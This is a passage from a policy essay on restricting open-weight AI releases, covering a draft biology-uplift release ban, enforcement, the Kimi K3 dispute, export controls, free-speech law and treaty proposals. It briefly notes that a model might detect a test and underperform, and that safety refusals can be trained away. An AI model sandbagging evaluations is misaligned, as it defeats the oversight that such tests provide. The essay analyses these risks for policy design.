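A law can also allow options between publishing weights and withholding them. Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, propose tiers of access based on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but is clearly useful to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. The proposal borrows from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive records under security rules. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

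The comparison with medical records is limited because leaked weights give everyone the capability, whereas a leaked database harms the people in it. This happened on a small scale when the weights of the first Llama leaked after Meta offered them to approved researchers. Downloads for approved researchers therefore suit models whose leak would be harmful but not catastrophic, and the sandbox is safer for the most dangerous models.

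*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the US developer Thinking Machines, proposes releasing a model in stages. Defenders first use the model through a hosted service. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it on the company's machines, vetted safety researchers can study its weights, and the public gets monitored access. The company publishes the weights only if the evidence from these stages supports it. Hosted fine-tuning keeps many of the benefits of openness while leaving the company in control. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in this stage.

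Before publishing its Inkling models, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions that no longer refused harmful requests. It found no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. That baseline changes as new open-weight models are released, and the company recognises that it will need more than this comparison as its models approach the frontier. It has not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop it. A legislature that adopted the plan would have to write those conditions itself, or the stages would only delay publication.

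### A worked example

Suppose a legislature wants to stop the release of models that would help beginners make pathogens. It bases the rule on a trial in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory work. A first draft might be:

> Nobody may publish the weights of an AI model that fails the laboratory test. A model fails if beginners who use it complete the task at least twice as often as beginners who have only the internet.

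The easiest way to evade a ban on models that fail a test is to skip the test, so the rule should forbid publication until a model has passed. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025, and nobody could run a trial for each. A cheap automated biology test can come first, with a trial only for models that score above a set level. Even the automated test would burden hobbyists, so small models could be exempt unless their developers have used specialised biological data or distilled a stronger model.

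A developer could also submit a model that refuses to discuss viruses, publish it after it passes and leave others to remove the refusals. The testers should first remove the refusals themselves, then train the model further in biology on a budget that a serious attacker might have. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that an attacker could spend at least a million dollars on computing.

"Only the internet" is also ambiguous. If the comparison group may use open-weight models, each new model will pass as long as it is only slightly better than the last, so the comparison group should have no AI.

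A model can also pass by luck. One that exactly doubles the success rate will score below double in about half of all trials, so a developer that ran three trials and submitted the best would pass about 88% of the time. The rule should require developers to register every trial in advance and count all the results. It should also put the burden of proof on the developer by letting a model pass only if the trial rules out a doubling with 95% confidence.

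This requires a fairly large trial. Let *p* be the success rate without AI, *q* the rate with the model and *n* the number of people in each group. For a model to have an 80% chance of passing, *n* has to be about

6.2 × [(1 − *p*)/*p* + (1 − *q*)/*q*] / [ln(2*p*/*q*)]².

If 20% of beginners succeed without AI and the model gives no help, each group in the test needs about 100 people. If the model raises the success rate to 26%, each group needs about 230. So a stricter rule makes testing slower and more expensive, including for models that turn out to be harmless.

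The word "publish" leaves two more gaps. A developer could post the differences from a lawful model, as Vicuna's makers did, or send the weights to a thousand "partners". And someone could take a model that has passed, train it on virology and publish the result. With these repairs, the rule might read:

> 1. Until a covered model has passed the laboratory test, nobody may give its weights, or files from which others could cheaply reconstruct them, to anyone except an approved recipient.
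> 2. A model is covered if it scores above the set level on the agency's automated biology test. Developers must submit a model to that test before publishing it if they used more than 10²⁴ operations to train it, or if they trained it on specialised biological data or the outputs of a covered model. Later training counts towards the total.
> 3. Before either test, the agency removes the model's refusals and spends up to $1 million training it further in biology.
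> 4. A model passes the laboratory test only if the combined results of all registered trials show with 95% confidence that beginners who use it succeed less than twice as often as beginners with the internet but no AI.
> 5. Anyone who adds biological training to a model that has passed must submit it again.
> 6. The agency must decide within 90 days. If it does not, the prohibition continues, but a court may appoint another licensed tester at the agency's expense.
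> 7. The agency must revise both tests every year. A developer may ask for a new decision once a year if defences have improved.

The threshold of 10²⁴ is set below the European one because the automated test costs little to run and the European threshold would have missed DeepSeek's V3. The doubling in the fourth clause is a political choice. If beginners almost never succeed without AI, even a tenfold improvement might be tolerable, while a doubling of their success rate from 20% to 40% might not be.

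The rule still has gaps. The test measures how much a model helps beginners, so a protein-design model useful only to experts could pass, and the legislature would need a separate test for such models. A model that detects the trial might perform below its ability. An approved recipient might leak the weights. The rule also lets the developer finish the model before anyone tests it, so a thief could take the weights during the agency's 90-day review of whether they are too dangerous to publish.

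## Enforcing the rule on developers, hosts and users

A government can enforce a release ban only against people it can find and punish. It can act at six points between the sale of the chips that train a model and the model's use.

| Point | What a government can do | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and rented computing | License sales and inspect data centres | Smuggled chips and chips already abroad |
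| Developer | Require tests, forbid publication, prosecute | Developers in other countries |
| Sites that host weights | Order them to delete files | Foreign sites and direct file sharing |
| Cloud companies | Forbid them to run the model for customers | Foreign clouds, and customers who load the weights themselves |
| Businesses that use the model | Forbid its use or make them disclose it | Renamed and altered copies |
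| Private copies | Punish possession | Almost everyone, unless the police search computers |

A domestic developer is the best target for enforcement, because one company holds the weights and a court can order it not to publish them. But many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The Chinese developer Z.AI is on the US Entity List, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, so American companies need a licence to supply it with controlled goods. The listing did not stop it from publishing GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

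Hugging Face, which hosts model weights, is an American company and would have to obey a US order to delete files. The order would not bind ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China.

Cloud companies matter most for enforcement on the largest models, which few people can run themselves. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often the best point of control. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company. If Moonshot can find these businesses to charge them, a government should also be able to find and stop them. Cloud companies that rent out bare machines are harder to control, because they may not know what customers load onto the machines.

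Businesses are easy to find, but it is hard to tell which models they use. The House committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating and looked closely at only three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. A company might not know that software it bought contains a renamed Chinese model.

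### The dispute over Kimi K3

American officials had discussed restricting Chinese models well before Kimi K3. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban importing AI technology developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Congress did not pass the bill, which, read literally, would have covered someone who downloaded a DeepSeek model at home.

The administration considered several narrower measures that year, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List and drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all these plans.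 In June 2026 an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

Kimi K3 revived the idea in July, because it came close to the best American models and cost much less. A White House official said its developer, Moonshot, had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled US models to build it, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan (2026), *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Moonshot denied distilling the models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Anthropic's Fable 5, the model Moonshot had supposedly copied, came out too late to have had much effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were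 "on the table", but Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

The first objection came from start-ups on 22 July, when the investment firm Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies warned that a ban would raise their costs while foreign competitors could still use any model. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. An Axios source said that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. The source named no company, and Amodei wrote a few days later that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban.

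In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing closed models, which explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A bill in Congress would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). By mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation, Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

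In November officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage reliance on the models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Airbnb said it used only a few Chinese models, all through approved American providers.

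In early December, American companies could still lawfully download, host and use Kimi K3. Sharma points out that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. In December 2025, for example, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

### Whether a ban can work once the files are online

A law that stops large companies from hosting and using a model can make it much less common, even if some copies survive. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and writes that model weights "cannot be embargoed like equipment or ripped out like radios". She is right that no government can erase every copy.

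Congress has already tried to enforce a ban through app stores and hosting companies. A law of April 2024 forbade them to distribute or support TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, unless its owner sold it. The law did not punish users. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, and Apple and Google removed the app from their American stores. They restored it a few weeks later, after President Trump declined to enforce the law.

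A similar law against Kimi K3 would have less effect, because a copy of the model works without Moonshot, while TikTok needs its owner's servers. The law would still affect most lawful use. A bank or hospital would not risk prosecution to save money on AI, and the American providers that Airbnb relies on would have to stop offering the model.

Congress would probably have to write such a law, because the existing powers fit badly:

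- **The Entity List** controls what Americans send to a listed company, not what they receive from it. Just Security calls the idea of using export controls against imports "puzzling". A listing might still frighten American companies away from a model.
- **Emergency economic powers** let the president block transactions with foreigners, but the statute makes an exception for "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception to block the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok.
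- **Trade law** lets the International Trade Commission keep out goods that infringe American intellectual property. Just Security recommends this route for complaints about distillation. But in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* that the commission's power covers physical goods and not data sent over the internet, so it could not stop a download.

A ban is harder to apply to altered copies. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how it would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A statute could cover any model trained from the banned weights, but inspectors would then have to prove that a model came from those weights. If the statute instead covered any model with a particular capability, they would only have to test for that capability.

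### Whether barring businesses stops criminals

For hacking, Amodei is largely right that a ban on business use would not stop criminals. They can download the weights, rent computers abroad or pay a Chinese company to run the model for them. Suppose 40% of the criminals who use open-weight models get them from American hosts, and 90% of those would switch to another source. A perfectly enforced ban on American hosting would then stop 4% of the criminals who use open-weight models. It would also have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

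The objection is weaker for the largest models and the least capable attackers. Someone who cannot set up 64 chips needs a host, and an attacker who plans badly may well choose an American one. But a government could catch such people more easily by letting American companies host the model and requiring them to verify their customers' identities and watch for misuse. A ban would send those customers to hosts the government can't supervise.

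Some supporters of a business ban also fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, as rural phone networks did on Huawei and ZTE. Sharma reports that the removal of that equipment was still unfinished after six years. A ban on business use would reduce this dependence even if it didn't reduce crime, but dependence is a reason to restrict Chinese models whether or not they are dangerous.

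Just Security proposes opening the American market to any model, Chinese or American, that passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. China already screens AI models before developers may offer them to the public there, although mainly for forbidden content. Requiring tests for access to the American market could influence a foreign developer before it publishes a model. Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3, and a company that wants American customers has a reason to submit its model for testing first. A developer that does not need the American market could ignore the tests.

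### What export controls can reach

Export controls have affected closed models, computing power and chips, but not published weights, a gap that Gomes calls the "open-weight paradox".

Export controls can work quickly on a closed model. Anthropic had to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 because a Commerce Department letter required a licence to export them to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic disabled them for Americans too because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

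The directive's legal basis was uncertain. Export controls had traditionally covered goods and technology sent abroad, whereas Anthropic's customers only sent questions to a model on its servers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that a customer with employees in Canada had asked a court to set the directive aside, arguing in part that it went beyond the department's powers. The department then lifted the controls (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). That may have left the court with nothing to decide, so the next company to receive such a letter won't know whether the letter is lawful.

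Washington can slow a Chinese developer before it has trained a model only by restricting its access to chips. Chinese companies had partly avoided the limits on buying chips by renting them in other countries. In November the Commerce Department moved to close this loophole with an interim final rule, as Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. An agency can put such a rule into effect before collecting public comments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies have needed a licence since 19 November for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

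Days later the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six other firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert chips to forbidden users but did not say any of them had done so (Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026)). The department can therefore act on suspicion, which makes enforcement faster but makes it easier to punish an innocent company.

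Congress may go further. In early December its leaders agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One would bar sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The government could still allow sales of the older H200 case by case.

Moonshot expects these controls to slow its releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind the closed models when it came out. By the time Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be 11 months behind if that release took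 six months, and 17 months behind if it took 12. The effect on the overall lag would be smaller if another Chinese developer with enough chips published first.

Chip controls also affect far more than dangerous models. A Chinese hospital that wants to read scans faster needs the same chips as Moonshot. And the controls don't stop people from running already public weights on chips they already own. Amodei supports the controls mainly to prevent authoritarian governments from gaining permanent military superiority, and he writes that whether a developer publishes its weights is irrelevant to that purpose.

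### The fight over exporting cryptography

The US government has tried before to stop software from spreading. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption programs as munitions, so exporting them required a licence. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP appeared on the internet in 1991 and soon spread overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the rules did not restrict books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed version of PGP and turned it back into a working program.

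Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. They also objected that officials had unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, and that applicants had no firm deadline for a decision and no access to a court.

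In 2000, an appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is speech, and that ruling stands. People often cite another appeal court's earlier decision in *Bernstein* as having settled the question, but that court withdrew its decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

### Whether weights are speech

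Like source code, weights are text a computer can use, but people cannot read them to learn an idea. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights function mainly as instructions for machines. Volunteers saved PGP with a book, but they could not have saved Kimi K3 that way. Its weights would fill almost two billion pages, at one byte per weight, two characters per byte and 3,000 characters a page.

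Another article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that a language model has a strong claim to be "pure speech" because it is made from human expression and models it. A government that wanted to restrict the model would then have to show that it had a compelling reason and that no less restrictive measure would work, which is the strictest test in American law. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between the two. It accepts that some laws about weights could be unconstitutional but doubts that a model's answers are communications from one human to another.

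Rozenshtein has the better argument about what weights do, but a court might not need to settle that dispute. In 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a federal appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting it online, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A ban on weights that help beginners make pathogens could rest on the same reasoning. A ban on all Chinese models would be harder to defend, because it would cover many that do nothing dangerous. The *Corley* order also shows the limits of enforcement, since other people kept posting the program.

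A release ban also faces a legal problem in the United States because it stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts are most suspicious of such rules, which are called prior restraints. The usual alternative is to punish people after they publish, but that cannot undo the release of weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they still classify a limit on open release as a prior restraint by an agency.

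A development ban may be easier to defend against free-speech objections, because training happens in a company's data centre and a limit on computing power does not depend on what anyone wants to say. A ban that also stopped scientists from publishing their research would lose this advantage. Mark and Scher call secrecy rules for AI research a classic prior restraint.

### Safeguards for a licensing system

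Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. Legislators can model these on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The court allowed a censor to hold back a film only briefly before a judge considered the case, and required the censor, not the cinema owner, to go to court and prove that the film was unlawful.

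A release ban that makes a developer pass a safety test first does nearly the opposite of what the *Freedman* conditions require, because the developer has to prove its case and the weights stay unpublished if the agency is late. To meet the conditions, a legislature could give the agency 90 days to clear the model or ask a judge to forbid its release. The judge would have another fixed period to decide, and the weights would stay unpublished until then. The government would have to show that the model had failed the test.

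This gives up some safety. If the agency had no result after 90 days, it would need other evidence, such as a high score on a cheap automated test, to persuade a judge to give it more time. If it had no evidence, the developer could publish. Legislators who want to avoid that have to pay for enough testers.

The Supreme Court requires fewer safeguards in licensing rules that don't depend on content. In 2002 it upheld Chicago's permit rules for large gatherings in parks without requiring the *Freedman* procedure, because the rules had clear standards and applicants could go to court. A rule on weights might be treated the same way, but its drafters cannot count on that. They also lose little by setting deadlines and allowing appeals, which protect developers from a slow or biased agency whether or not weights are speech.

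### A lawsuit to halt development

Some campaigners have asked a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models instead of waiting for Congress to act. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

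The plaintiffs do not need a statute about AI, because California's unfair competition law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A judge can also order a company to stop the practice. The companies would find it awkward to argue that the danger is imaginary, because their own leaders have warned of it.

But private plaintiffs under that law must show that the practice has already cost them money or property, and a threat to humanity is mostly a future harm. California judges can also decline cases that would require them to decide complex questions of economic policy. A judge who granted the request would have to decide which models count as the most advanced, how to check what the companies are training and when the ban should end, without a regulator's staff. The order would bind the companies in the case, which do not include Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.AI.

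## Getting rival governments and laboratories to agree

An American court or legislature cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing a model's weights. If nine of the ten laboratories able to build a dangerous model withhold the weights and the tenth posts them, anyone can download the model. A release ban therefore works only if every laboratory able to build the model either complies willingly or is made to comply by its government.

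### The unilateralist's curse

This problem arises even when everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group whose members can each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a discovery. Each member wants to take the step only if it would do good overall, but each can misjudge this. Since any member can act alone, whether the step is taken depends on the most optimistic one. The larger the group, the more likely someone is to be optimistic enough to take a harmful step.

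Suppose each of *N* laboratories has a probability *p* of misjudging a dangerous release as safe, and they judge independently. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With ten laboratories and a 10% chance each, the chance of it happening at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If better testing cut each laboratory's chance to 1%, the overall chance would fall to about 10%.

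Real laboratories do not judge independently. If all ten relied on the same tests and made the same mistakes, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of error would be only 10%. But the model leaves out self-interest. A company that expects to win customers by publishing has a reason to read doubtful evidence favourably, which raises *p*.

In the late 1970s, the few governments that knew how a hydrogen bomb works kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and decided to publish it, because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. The US government won a temporary court order against the article in 1979, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information from another source.

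Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. Members can share their evidence before deciding. They can demand stronger evidence, because whoever goes ahead has probably overestimated the benefits. Or they can leave the decision to the group, for instance by majority vote. If six of the ten laboratories had to approve a release, the chance of approving the dangerous one would fall from 65% to about 1 in 6,800.

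A post called *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse does not affect rational actors, who would allow for it. Another, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often brought progress. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. Such cases are a good reason not to put every publication to a vote, but they are a weaker reason when a single mistake could cause a pandemic.

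National laws can stop the laboratories in one country from acting alone, but the same problem arises between countries, because the government that most favors a release will allow it. In 2026, China's government was often the one that most favored releasing open-weight models.

### China's position on open weights

On 17 July 2026, the day Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The official English version of his speech, *Full text* (2026), also calls for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, and for better measures to "forestall loss of control". Xi objects to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far or put their own security above that of others. Beijing could raise the same objection to a release ban drafted in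 Washington.

Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum*, says this was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. She is unsure whether he shares the worries of AI safety researchers abroad. Another contributor, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers may publish.

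Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who took the speech as a full endorsement of open weights. He notes that Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, and he thinks they have not yet decided how to balance the two for open weights. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so he infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

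Webster also explains what China gains from open models. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, undercut expensive American rivals, and help start-ups attract money and talent. They also let a company short of chips reach users without running the model for all of them. He doubts that fear of dissidents will end the policy, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need costly hardware. He thinks a growing risk of cyberattacks on China could end it.

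In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

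Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes an outright ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The ban does more to protect Chinese secrets than to protect foreigners from dangerous models. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

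The draft does not ban releases, but if the final rules treat the first publication of a restricted model as an export, a developer will need a licence before posting the weights, and officials will be able to refuse it. The American export rule of January 2025 would have given the US government no such power, because it exempted all published weights. The Chinese government may therefore be able to block a release before the US government can, though it might use that power to keep an advantage rather than to improve safety.

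### The 2026 summits

When Xi visited Washington in September, he and President Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

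The two governments used different names for the subject. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used "AI". More importantly, Berkowitz notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The published outcomes included no limit on releasing or developing models.

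Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). But in a speech at the Shenzhen summit, Trump had promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit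 ahead of rare joint meeting*, 2026).

An incident channel could still be useful for open weights. If one country found that a newly published model was helping people make a pathogen, it could warn the other within hours, but people would already have copies. Sharing test methods would help more, because it could influence a developer's decision about whether to publish a model.

### Three proposals to stop development

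Campaigners and researchers have gone much further than the two presidents. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, drew more than 200 signatories, including well-known AI scientists and former national leaders. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and kinds of AI to prohibit. The organisers' examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons, letting it copy itself without human approval, and building systems that nobody can switch off. They wanted governments to choose the final list and an independent body to check that everyone kept to it.

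The call was broad, which made it easier to sign but left the hard decisions for later. Some of the suggested lines concern how people use AI, which an inspector could not check by examining a model. The Trump administration rejected the approach within days, telling the UN Security Council that it opposed centralised international control of AI. In early December 2026, weeks before the deadline, the United States and China had agreed on nothing close to what the call proposed. DigiChina contributor Xiaomeng Lu still thinks that as Chinese models improve, China's leaders have more reason to address such concerns, because they want foreign customers to trust the models.

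The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is a single sentence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last at least until scientists broadly agreed that development could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

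The statement does not explain how anyone would detect a breach. Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI in the Trump White House, objected that it was too vague to turn into policy. Its supporters can answer that it sets out an aim, and that governments write the details after they accept the aim. A treaty would need a measurable limit, because a laboratory cannot tell in advance exactly which training run will produce a superintelligence. It would also need another name for what it bans, because the White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

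The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty with such limits in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and keep it where inspectors could check its use. Training DeepSeek's V3 in 2024 took more than three times the permitted number of operations, so the treaty would stop developers from training new models at the scale leading companies have used for years.

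The draft would also forbid research that reduces the computation needed to train advanced AI or makes the treaty harder to verify, and members would have to stop people from funding or publishing it. Without this ban, better training methods could soon make a limit on chips ineffective. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would take about five years to complete 10²⁴ operations. If better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, after two years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about six months.

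Illegal research would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre, since a few people can do it with ordinary computers. To detect it, MIRI's draft treaty relies on interviews with researchers, intelligence gathering and protection for people who report breaches. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would also face the free-speech problem that Mark and Scher describe.

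Critics also fear how enforcing such plans would affect everyone else. Jeremy Howard's warning that governments would have to monitor people's computers also applies to this treaty, although its threshold of 16 expensive chips would exempt almost every individual. The draft would let members act against a country building superintelligence, using force as a last resort, so a mistaken accusation could start a war. MIRI accepts that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

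MIRI supports openly releasing some models. Its head, Malo Bourgon, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he objected to spreading very powerful models "openly in perpetuity", but that developers should open every model that does not pose such risks (transcript on openparliament.ca).

### What laboratories withhold voluntarily

Laboratories can hold back weights without a treaty. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built a copy and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy, and OpenAI released the full model in November.

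GPT-2 turned out to do little harm, so the graduates may well have been right to publish. But the episode shows how restraint fails. Discussion persuaded one person not to publish, but a single release by others was enough to make his restraint pointless.

Meta, for years the best-known American supporter of open weights, withheld the weights of Muse Spark in 2026. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that the model's chemical and biological abilities had crossed Meta's "high risk" threshold before the company added safeguards. Meta later released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough for a personal device, which Hedlin (2026) links to in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. It also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

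Meta held back its riskiest model and published a small one, which is much what a good release ban would require. But Meta chose the threshold and ran the tests itself, and it can change its mind. A competitor gets no safety benefit from Meta's caution unless it is equally cautious, and it may gain customers if it is not. Alibaba, Google and others were ready to supply developers who had built on Llama.

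Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen partners, while Z.AI held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks and then published it. These decisions affect how soon a capability spreads, but preventing its spread requires every capable laboratory to withhold it. Laboratories could promise one another to wait, but competition law makes such agreements between rivals risky. A government may have to authorise the agreement, and it can do so only for companies under its own law.

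### How to join without going first

A government that bans open release alone gives up the benefits of open release at once and gains little safety. The standard remedy is a treaty that binds nobody until enough countries have ratified it. The choice of required countries can greatly affect how soon the treaty takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear test explosions requires ratification by 44 named states, and three decades later it was still not in force. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed only 11 countries, provided they accounted for two-thirds of the world's use, and it took effect less than 16 months after governments adopted it.

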